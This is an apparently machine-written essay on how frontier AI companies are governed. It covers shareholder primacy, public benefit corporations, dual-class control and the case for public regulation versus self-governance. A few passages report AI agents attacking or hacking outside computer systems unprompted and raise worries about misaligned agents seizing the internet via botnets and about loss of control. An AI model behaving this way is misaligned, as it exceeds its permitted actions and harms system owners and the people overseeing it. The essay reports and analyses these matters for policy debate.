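# Shareholder Value and Public Accountability in the Companies That Build the Most Powerful AI

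## Whom company directors answer to, and who controls the leading AI developers

A handful of companies, which writers on AI policy call frontier developers, train the most capable AI systems. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (part of Alphabet), Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which has belonged to the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. They are private businesses funded by investors, and in most of them the directors owe legal duties to those investors. Their products also affect people who own no shares. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who made the decision an externality. When externalities are large, a company's financial worth to its owners (shareholder value) can conflict with the interests of everyone else, and the long dispute over whom a company should answer to becomes a practical one.

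Suppose a developer has finished training a model that would bring in several billion dollars a year. Its testers believe the model might help a person of modest skill shut down a hospital network, but they cannot say how likely that is. A rival will have a similar model on sale within two months. The company would receive the revenue from a release, while hospitals and their patients would bear most of any damage. The chief executive wants to release the model, but the board of directors can overrule the chief executive because it hires and fires them. Who can overrule the board depends on company law, who holds the votes that elect it, and whether any public body has power over the release.

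### Shareholder primacy and the stakeholder view

Shareholder primacy is the doctrine that directors should run a company for the financial benefit of its shareholders. Its best-known legal source is the Michigan Supreme Court's decision in *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919). The Dodge brothers, minority shareholders in Ford, sued after Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends to build a large new plant and cut the price of cars. Ford was fairly open about wanting to benefit people other than shareholders. The trial court ordered a dividend and blocked the plant. According to Kawaguchi, the Supreme Court upheld the dividend order but allowed the plant. The judges also wrote that a company exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose how to pursue that aim but may not replace it with another.

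Lawyers disagree about how much this passage settles. ProMarket, which reprints it, calls the ruling influential although it binds no court outside Michigan. Rhee (2023) calls the passage a gratuitous remark. The outcome partly supports Rhee, because the judges did not interfere with Ford's investment plan.

The economist Milton Friedman made the moral case half a century later. In *A Friedman doctrine*, Friedman (1970) argued that an executive is an employee of the company's owners. If "social responsibility" means anything in that job, it must mean acting against the owners' interests, for instance by cutting pollution more than the law requires and more than is profitable. The executive is then in effect taxing other people and deciding alone how to spend their money. Taxing and spending are government functions, controlled by elections, legislatures and courts. Friedman objected that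 executives are not elected to perform them, and that skill at running a firm does not make someone an expert on inflation or poverty.

Friedman's position on the release decision is fairly clear. The executive should obey the law, respect what Friedman called ethical custom, deceive nobody, and otherwise do what makes money. If the public wants the model held back, its legislators must require it. The doctrine therefore depends on a working government far more than its reputation suggests. Friedman anticipated the objection that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics, and answered that people who say this have failed to persuade their fellow citizens and want to win by undemocratic means. That is a good answer when a legislature has examined a danger and chosen to tolerate it, but a poor one when lawmakers have never seen the evidence because the developer's own testers hold it.

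The rival view is stakeholder theory, which holds that directors should weigh the interests of everyone the company affects, including workers, customers and neighbours. Zingales, in *Friedman's Principle, 50 years Later*, traces the debate to the early 1930s, when Adolf Berle and E. Merrick Dodd argued the two sides in the *Harvard Law Review*. In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, publicly rejected the idea that shareholder value comes first. Meaghe (2020), writing in the *Financial Times*, thought that businesses had changed their rhetoric more than their conduct.

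A stakeholder board deciding on the release would count the hospitals' expected losses even if the company would never have to pay for them. This makes the theory attractive, since law and contract rarely anticipate every harm. But the board's duty is hard to enforce, because directors can defend almost any decision by appealing to one of half a dozen interests.

A textbook chapter, Boise State's *Who is Milton Friedman*, suggests that people may exaggerate the differences between the two camps, and that seems right for much of a company's daily business. Friedman did not object to a firm spending money on its home town if this helped it recruit. A developer that cares only about profit will still hold back a model that would wreck its reputation. The camps disagree about harm to outsiders that never affects the company's finances.

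### What the law requires of directors

The law does not require directors to extract as much profit as possible every quarter, though many people believe it does. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully for those they serve. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) explains that directors of an ordinary company must try to maximise its value over the long term for the stockholders, and may consider other groups only as a means to that end. The wording of this standard comes from *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), in which a Meta shareholder argued that directors should also count the losses that Meta's conduct inflicted on the other companies in a diversified investor's portfolio. The court dismissed the suit, so directors' duties do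 not extend to losses that a company causes its shareholders through their other holdings.

Judges check only part of what directors ought to do. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors made a proper decision if they informed themselves, had no personal stake in it and acted in good faith, and it does not review whether the decision was wise. To overcome this presumption, a plaintiff has to prove a conflict of interest, bad faith, gross carelessness, or a choice so senseless that it wastes the company's assets.

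A board could therefore hold the risky model back for six months with almost no legal risk, citing the lawsuits and lost customers that a disaster would bring. A board that read the test reports and released the model would be nearly as safe from shareholder lawsuits. A board would be vulnerable if it announced, as Henry Ford did, that it was giving up profit for the public's sake, with nothing in return for the owners.

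In one situation, the sale of control, Delaware law requires the directors of an ordinary company to seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. This rule is called the *Revlon* doctrine, after a 1986 case. Even if the company had been cautious about releases for years, its directors could not accept a lower offer because the buyer was more careful. A 2025 amendment to the Delaware statute made such sales harder to challenge when disinterested directors approve them, but it did not change this duty.

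If lawsuits are this weak, the pressure for profit must come largely from shareholders' power to elect the board and to sell their shares. If the price drops far enough, a buyer can collect a majority of the shares and install new directors. Friedman relied on these powers when he predicted that a company's owners, including any who took over after the share price fell, would fire a public-spirited executive.

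Executive pay is a less visible influence. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the only financial performance measure in its executive pay programme is relative total shareholder return, meaning the return on Alphabet's shares ranked against the companies in the S&P 100 index. Over the three years from 2023 to 2025, Alphabet ranked at about the 93rd percentile, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, received about 1.35 million shares, double the target award. Alphabet's compensation committee maintains that long horizons discourage short-term risks, and they probably do. But harm to the public, such as a damaged hospital network, affects this measure only to the extent that it moves Alphabet's share price.

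AI developers also need money because frontier models cost a great deal to train. Whoever supplies the next round of capital can set terms before handing it over, without going to court.

### How a public benefit corporation differs

Friedman allowed that owners might set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, in which case its managers should serve that purpose. Since 2013, Delaware has offered the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter states a public benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic both use this form, with further layers of control.

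The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* statute requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. The hospitals appear to be among those affected, so a PBC board could keep the model off the market for their sake and record that reason in its minutes. An ordinary board would be unwise to do so.

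Only shareholders may sue to enforce the balancing duty. Together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. In a listed company worth $1 trillion, 2% would be $20 billion, so the $2 million threshold would apply, and any sizeable pension fund could meet it. A hospital that owned no shares could not bring such a suit, however much it had lost. Under the statute, directors also owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. The hospital might still sue the company for negligence, as it might sue any company, but the PBC form gives it no additional rights.

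If everyone affected could sue, directors would face contradictory claims over every serious decision, and judges would end up balancing the competing interests for them. Shutting the public out avoids this, but it leaves the people whom the balancing duty is meant to protect dependent on investors to enforce it. They may not even learn how the board sees its own performance, because the statute requires a report on the public benefit only every two years and only to stockholders, unless the charter or bylaws require more.

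The first judicial test came on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing*. MPower Financing, a PBC, had run short of cash early in 2025. A committee of independent directors accepted a rescue from two existing lenders that would lift their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee should have sought the best price. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the court held the *Revlon* duty to pursue the best value for stockholders does not bind PBC directors, who must balance all three interests even in a sale of control. The court dismissed the claims under a statutory safe harbour, which protects a decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Greco and Guarnera compare the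 safe harbour to a business judgment rule written into statute.

The stockholders had made only a financial complaint, about how the committee tested the market. They never argued that it had neglected the public benefit, and nobody else was entitled to make that argument. On this evidence, the PBC form loosens directors' obligations to investors without creating an enforceable obligation to anyone else. MPower's directors had all the legal freedom that the form provides, but control of the company was still set to pass to the people with the cash.

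### What public accountability requires

People use "accountability" loosely in this debate. The usual definition in political science comes from the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, who in 2007 described it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Accountability is public when the forum is a public body, such as a regulator, a court or a legislature. For the risky model, public accountability would mean an agency that could demand the test reports, question the executives, conclude that the danger was too great, and block the release or impose a penalty.

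Transparency alone falls short of accountability. If a developer publishes its test results, journalists or customers may use them to put pressure on the company, but nobody has the standing to demand a better answer or the power to act on a bad one. Good intentions also fall short. The directors may be sincerely cautious, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether they are, and have no remedy if the directors change their minds or leave. Accountability determines who may object and with what effect, but it does not guarantee good decisions, since a forum can be slow, ignorant or partisan.

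Company law already contains a complete system of accountability by this definition. The annual meeting is the forum, disclosure rules impose the duty to explain, shareholders pass judgment by voting, and the consequence is that they can remove directors. However, the system serves shareholders, and at several of the leading AI developers most shareholders have no real power to remove directors.

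### Who holds the votes

The reason is dual-class stock. A company issues shares with one vote each, or none, to the public and shares with ten votes each to its founders, so the founders can sell most of the economic value of the business and still outvote everyone else.

Mark Zuckerberg has more than 61% of the votes at Meta and 14% of the economic interest, according to a pension plan whose proposal for equal votes is printed in Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). The plan puts support for its idea among outside shareholders at 88% in 2025, but the share structure did not change. Meta's board replies that the structure lets directors and managers concentrate on the long term. The case had a forum, an explanation and a strongly negative judgment, but it lacked the consequences that are also part of Bovens's definition of accountability.

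Friedman did not object to a sole proprietor giving up profit for a good cause, because such a person spends their own money. A founder in Zuckerberg's position does not fit this exception, because other investors bear about 86 cents of every dollar of value that Meta forgoes. According to the same proposal, Meta lost $214 billion in market value in October 2025 after its spending on AI alarmed investors. A founder insulated from investors could accept such a loss either to build faster or to hold a model back.

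Alphabet's ten-vote shares give Larry Page and Sergey Brin about 53% of the votes between them, so they control the company as long as they agree. Both sit on the board. All ten shareholder proposals failed at the June 2026 annual meeting.

SpaceX goes furthest in concentrating control. It told investors in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Elon Musk would hold about 82% of the votes after its share sale, and that the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, would alone elect a majority of the board. Musk controls the Class B shares, and only their holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman. Investors still bought about $85.7 billion of shares, based on the gross proceeds reported in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

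SpaceX's other shareholders have little recourse in the courts. Texas, where the company is incorporated, lets it bar anyone with less than 3% of the shares from suing on its behalf, and it does so. Its bylaws also require shareholders to arbitrate disputes and waive class actions and jury trials, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported a letter in which the overseers of several investment funds objected that no other large American issuer was so insulated from accountability.

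Microsoft is the exception among the four. It has a single class of common stock with one vote per share and no controlling shareholder, and its largest shareholders are fund managers investing other people's savings. Its directors face the pressures of shareholder primacy much as textbooks describe them.

Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) defend founder control in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*. They argue that its critics misread Berle and Means, whose 1932 classic warned that when ownership is scattered among many small holders, hired managers with no stake of their own can do as they please. A dominant shareholder prevents this, they say, and Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders used such power to back investments that took a decade to pay off. The critics answer that a founder's voting power comes to exceed their financial stake over time, and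 that a founder who has sold shares has less to lose from bad decisions. Both arguments concern returns to investors, and neither covers effects on the hospital or its patients.

Who could stop the release varies by company. At Microsoft, shareholders could in principle replace a board that took the risk, or one that refused it. At Meta and SpaceX one person has the final decision, and at Alphabet two people do. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, Anthropic's trust and the five classes of stock described in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, are attempts to give that decision to someone else. Directors could answer to shareholders, founders or the public, but power taken from shareholders tends to pass to founders. Super-voting shares give it to founders directly, and a benefit charter leaves it with directors whom founders may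 well have chosen. The public can stop a release only through law, and only if a legislature creates a body that can demand an explanation and act on the answer.

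## The case for answering to public authority

People who want a public body to have power over frontier developers tend to combine three arguments. The first is that a developer would bear little of the harm its models may do. The second is that any developer that slows down to be careful loses ground to its competitors. The third is that nobody has given developers' executives the right to take risks with other people's lives. It helps to separate these arguments because they rest on different premises and favour somewhat different laws.

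### Harm that falls on outsiders

The premises of the externality argument are that a model can seriously harm people who neither own the developer nor buy from it, that the developer will pay for only part of this harm, and that whoever decides on a release considers mainly the developer's own gains and losses. If all three are true, a company will sometimes release a model that does more harm than good, without breaking the law or misjudging its own interests.

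Suppose the model that might help someone shut down a hospital network would earn its developer $2 billion if released now, but with a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm to outsiders. The company's equity is worth $100 billion. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only the value of their shares, and a disaster can cost them at most $100 billion. A 1% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion. The release earns $2 billion, so it leaves shareholders $1 billion ahead on average.

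A 1% chance of $500 billion in harm is an expected loss of $5 billion for society as a whole. Subtracting the $2 billion of earnings leaves an expected net loss of $3 billion. Outsiders bear $4 billion of the expected harm because the company would have no money left to compensate them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is a worry rather than a measurement, but he has access to the models.

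The example leaves out users, who often get far more value from a good model than they pay for it. If users also gain $10 billion in benefits that the company cannot capture in its prices, the social result changes sign.

| Expected result of releasing now | Without the user benefit | With the user benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | +$1 billion | +$1 billion |
| Everyone else | −$4 billion | +$6 billion |
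| Society as a whole | −$3 billion | +$7 billion |

The shareholders' result is the same in both columns, so the company would release the model either way, and its decision to release is not evidence that release is a good idea. But an official who considered only the hospitals would block the model in both cases, and in the second would forfeit $7 billion of expected value.

The answer also depends on the probability of disaster. Shareholders gain from a release as long as that probability is below 2%. Society gains only if it is below 0.4%, or below 2.4% when the benefit to users is included. With that benefit included, a company facing a 2.2% risk would hold back a model that would benefit society. I know of no method that can reliably distinguish 0.4% from 2.4% for a kind of disaster that has never happened.

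Wrongly blocking a release does real harm, which is easy to overlook because the people harmed never find out. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* gives an example from medicine. New drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through American and European regulators, partly because the system is built on the assumption that most candidates are ineffective or unsafe. Accident statistics do not include the patients who would have benefited in the meantime.

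A regulator can also ask for a delay instead of a ban. Suppose a three-month wait costs a quarter of the $12 billion in earnings and user benefit, but gives the developer time to fix flaws, cutting the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.2%. The expected gain to society is then $8 billion, compared with $7 billion from releasing now. The externality argument therefore gives much more support to an agency that weighs benefits as well as harms and can ask for delays than to one that only blocks releases.

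### Whether lawsuits and insurance already solve the problem

One objection is that companies already pay for the harm they carelessly cause when victims sue, and insurers charge more to cover dangerous conduct. If this works, the developer bears the cost, and no official needs to approve anything in advance.

The objection is stronger for the largest companies than the example suggests. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are each worth more than $500 billion and could in principle pay the full amount. A company that had to do so would expect to lose $3 billion on the release, so its board would presumably refuse to approve it.

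Full liability, however, goes wrong once we account for users. The company would pay for all the harm but collect none of the $10 billion, so it would withhold a model that society expects to gain $7 billion from. Courts reduce this problem by generally holding a company liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. But then a developer whose model causes harm despite reasonable care owes nothing, and the hospital bears the loss.

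The hospital would also struggle to prove its case. It would have to show that the developer's model, rather than a rival's, made the attack possible, and that the developer fell below a standard of care that courts have barely begun to define. The developer could blame the criminal who chose to carry out the attack.

Insurance does not fill the gap if companies can choose how much to buy. A company with $100 billion to lose has no reason to insure against the other $400 billion of a $500 billion loss, since it would never have to pay that part. At a 1% risk, a fair premium for the full amount would be $5 billion, enough to make the release unprofitable. But only a law could force the company to buy such a policy, and it is hard to imagine an insurer that could pay a claim that large.

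Amodei wants AI developers to face both liability and regulation. In his November 2026 essay, quoted at length in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that developers should stay liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying an AI statute should not protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agrees that liability is vital but is not enough on its own.

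Liability seems inadequate for catastrophes, because damages cannot compensate the dead, and a company that a $100 billion judgment would destroy has no further reason to fear one of $500 billion. Liability mostly works for harms that a company can pay for and a plaintiff can trace, which is a good reason to limit release approval to catastrophic risks and leave the rest to the courts.

### A company that cannot afford caution alone

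The race argument would hold even if every developer meant well. Its premises are that caution takes time, that a rival who skips it will take customers and capital, and that no company can force its rivals to be cautious.

Suppose that two similar developers each have a model like the one in the three-month delay example. If both release now, each company's shareholders expect to gain $1 billion, as before. If both wait, each company gives up $0.5 billion of earnings but cuts its expected loss from $1 billion to $0.2 billion, and ends up with $1.3 billion. But suppose that a company waiting alone loses a further $1 billion of earnings to its rival, which leaves it with $0.3 billion and the rival with $2 billion. Each company then does better by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both release and end up with $1 billion instead of $1.3 billion.

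Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that made both companies wait would be worth $0.3 billion to each, not counting the benefit to hospitals. So a company that cares only about profit can have a reason to ask for regulation.

The best testimony to this pressure comes from people who work under it. In the public letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". The letter had 1,134 signatures when it appeared on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and several senior people at Google.

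They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not call for an immediate slowdown or endorse a particular regulator. One of them, John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that developers would start designing such tools voluntarily rather than wait for the state. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented more bluntly that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

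That last remark is a little too strong. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they held back work on new models this autumn, so competition allows some caution. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is a substantial delay when American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". On that account, a company can delay for weeks on its own without falling too far behind, but probably not for a year.

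Amodei also believes that competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Other companies then tend to take an interest in that practice. This may well raise the average standard, but the danger comes from the least careful developer. According to Amodei, "the defection of one company" is enough to put the public at risk (quoted in Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

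The companies would have difficulty agreeing among themselves to wait, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products. Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Without penalties, a company would also be most tempted to break an agreement when all the others were keeping it.

National law has a similar weakness, because an American statute does not bind Chinese developers. According to Stanton, Amodei's answer is to slow China down with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, blocks on remote access to data centres, tighter security, and action against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that these measures will gain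 enough time. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is far shorter than that. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown.

Lifland's position is more consistent. Anyone who thinks companies cannot be trusted to slow down alone should think the same of countries. Export controls let a government hold back a foreign rival, a power no company has over its competitors, but they only lengthen the lead that Lifland considers too short.

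### Who agreed to the risk

The consent argument does not depend on whether a release's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. In the version of the example where society's expected gain is $7 billion, most of the gain goes to users, while a patient who has never used the model could die in a hospital that it helped to shut down. The argument's premises are that people may not impose a serious risk on others without their agreement, or that of an institution entitled to act for them, and that executives and shareholders are not such an institution. They are therefore not entitled to decide on the release, even if they would decide well.

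In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) responds to a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin objects that "Nobody elected Altman to make that choice". Friedman used much the same premise to argue that executives should stick to making money and not tax people for the good of society. If he is right, it is hard to see why an unelected executive may endanger people for the same purpose.

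Austin is nearly as critical of the government. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of the main AI companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on controls and audits. Weeks earlier, Trump had threatened developers with criminal and regulatory action if they slowed down. Austin objects that a few officials and executives settled these matters in private, and wants governance that is representative, transparent and accountable. On this view, a deal with the president cannot replace a law that a legislature has debated in public. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, also rejects leaving the matter to the companies. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, he stresses the need to ensure that AI developers' decisions serve the public interest.

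Polls suggest that most Americans want more control of AI. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be introduced. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

The wording of the questions limits what these numbers can show. The pause item, as Austin reports it, combines AI development with data centres, which some people oppose because they fear higher electricity bills. The Quinnipiac question includes a drawback, which makes the 86% more impressive, but respondents may not have pictured delayed medicines or lost income. "Independent" standards could also come from a private body. Of these results, only the 57% clearly shows support for a state role.

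The consent argument also faces a philosophical difficulty, because drivers and chemical plants endanger strangers every day without asking each one for permission. Democracies deal with this by letting legislatures set the terms, and one could argue that a legislature that has passed no law has accepted the risk. The patient who votes against an AI law and loses has not personally agreed to anything either. The consent argument can justify requiring a fair public procedure in which lawmakers know what they are permitting, but such a procedure cannot guarantee that everyone exposed to the risk has agreed to it.

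A right to sue does not meet this demand. Compensation may make up for a loss, but the person who suffered it may still have had no say beforehand.

### Why developers ask for binding rules

Companies usually fight regulation, but on 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both published appeals for limits (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that week that "there is no path forward without regulation".

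Amodei had been moving in this direction for months. Until 2026 Anthropic mainly supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei explains in the June essay that nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Then Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier AI could threaten cybersecurity, and Amodei concluded that it was time for binding regulation.

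Amodei's proposal is modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. He compares frontier AI to aeroplanes, cars and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed. A qualified third party would have to test models above a certain level of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, but only on those grounds and with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic's accompanying proposal, as The Decoder describes it, would also require developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and would include a system for assigning evaluators so that companies could not seek out a lenient one.

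By September Amodei was worried about the speed of AI development as well as the safety of each product. Amodei's first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others.

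Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous. Karpf argues that the development of any new technology "bends toward money" and that regulation matters because it changes what is profitable. But Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, because those supervisors are there by government requirement, backed by the threat of heavy fines. Evaluators invited in by a company, Karpf argues, would either draw a salary from the industry they were checking or earn a fraction of what the company employees working beside them earned, and soon apply for jobs there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

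The criticism of voluntary evaluators is persuasive. Karpf's wider charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is less fair, since in the June essay Amodei had already asked for the government to have the power to block releases. In November he went further and proposed five principles for legislation.

The first is risk assessment, which a developer would have to do each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Starting this early matters because a model can do damage before the company sells it. The developer would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly. Stanton reports that the most sensitive details would go only to evaluators or regulators.

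Under the principle of testing and auditing, government agencies or organisations they license would test every frontier model. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block training, internal use or commercial release, following a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but expects contested judgement calls, because the science of measuring these risks is so immature. Lifland would still rather have the government make those calls than trust companies to weigh the risks of their own activities.

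The third principle would require every frontier developer to have embedded evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. This addresses Karpf's point about legal force, but not the one about pay.

The next measure is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could extend the wait. Lifland estimates that such a rule, if it applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These forecasts suggest a short but useful delay, though they are medians from the group's own model and carry wide uncertainty.

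The final principle is to pace the whole industry. Amodei seems to prefer stopping the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland would rather limit the computing power companies can use for AI research.

Together, the principles would meet Bovens's definition of public accountability much better than a transparency law does, because developers would have to explain themselves to a public body that could stop them. They also fit the race argument closely, since every American developer would face the same delays. But a uniform slowdown tends to keep developers in their current order, and Karpf observed in September that Anthropic was winning. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the companies it should restrain.

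Anthropic's lobbying has been more guarded than its chief executive's essays. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises a confidential draft bill that the company showed lawmakers in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it already was to stop a dangerous model. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*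 (2026).

A case like the hospital model could depend on how "imminent" is interpreted. The possible damage is 500 times the draft's threshold, but a developer's lawyers would surely argue that a 1% chance is not imminent. Amodei's November wording, "an unacceptable risk to the public", would give an agency far more discretion.

OpenAI's proposal is less developed. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, may become relative to people. As Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be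 shared so that cautious developers do not fall behind. They say that OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

They suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a common metric. Its advantage is that it is a single number, but it would not directly show whether a model could help someone attack a hospital. They propose setting the first threshold according to whether people can still monitor what the models do.

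Altman and Brockman accept part of the consent argument, because they think society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. But Constantin notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to developers that exceeded it. Without checks and penalties, developers would answer mainly to each other.

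## The case for industry self-governance

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House accord, which made self-governance the American government's approach to AI risk. Under self-governance, companies write, apply and check their own rules without being required to by law. Trump told reporters that day, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

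Supporters of self-governance can argue that developers are better placed than officials to prevent harm from their models, and that a careless developer suffers enough to keep most developers careful. They can make this argument while accepting that models can harm outsiders and that competition rewards haste.

### Why companies might govern themselves well

A developer's staff have watched a model throughout its training. They can test versions the public never sees and read the logs when something goes wrong. A government agency has to ask for this access and then compete with employers that pay far more to hire people who can interpret the results. *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, both stress each company's responsibility for the safety of its own products. Both have also played down fears of runaway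 AI.

Knowledge inside a company helps only if the people in charge act on it. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If that report is right, OpenAI had the knowledge it needed, but a regulator that knew much less might have done better by taking the warnings seriously.

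Another argument is that rules written early tend to address the wrong risks. Amodei held this view until 2026, and the history of the EU's AI Act offers some support for it. The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared the following year, and lawmakers added a chapter on such models in the middle of negotiations. Safety methods are changing too, so a law that prescribed today's safeguards might slow the adoption of better ones. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that companies need room to innovate in safety and security as well as in capability.

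This is a good argument for waiting or for writing flexible laws, but it weakens as the risks become clearer, which is why Amodei gave it up.

Companies can also change course much faster than legislatures. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September because of safety concerns, whereas the European Union needed more than three years to turn the Commission's proposal into law. However, a company can drop a precaution just as quickly, and a rival's product launch may give it a reason to do so.

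The most important argument for self-governance is that carelessness hurts the company itself. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes Trump as saying: "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake." Huang made the point more gently at the White House: "Safety is how trust is earned." Customers can leave a careless developer, and so can its engineers, who are scarce and easily find work elsewhere. Insurers can raise its premiums, though this matters less when a company chooses how much cover to buy.

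In the hospital network example, these pressures seemed too weak because the release would earn $2 billion against an expected loss to shareholders of only $1 billion. But a board also worries about failures well short of catastrophe. Suppose a hasty release also carries a 20% chance of an embarrassing incident that would cost the company $6 billion in lost business. That raises the expected loss by $1.2 billion to $2.2 billion, which is more than the release would earn.

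The threat of reputational damage from common mishaps could therefore help prevent rare disasters. This works only if outsiders hear about the mishaps, the precautions against them also prevent disasters, and the damage is large enough. If the chance of an embarrassing incident is 10% instead of 20%, the total expected loss falls to $1.6 billion and the board has a financial reason to go ahead.

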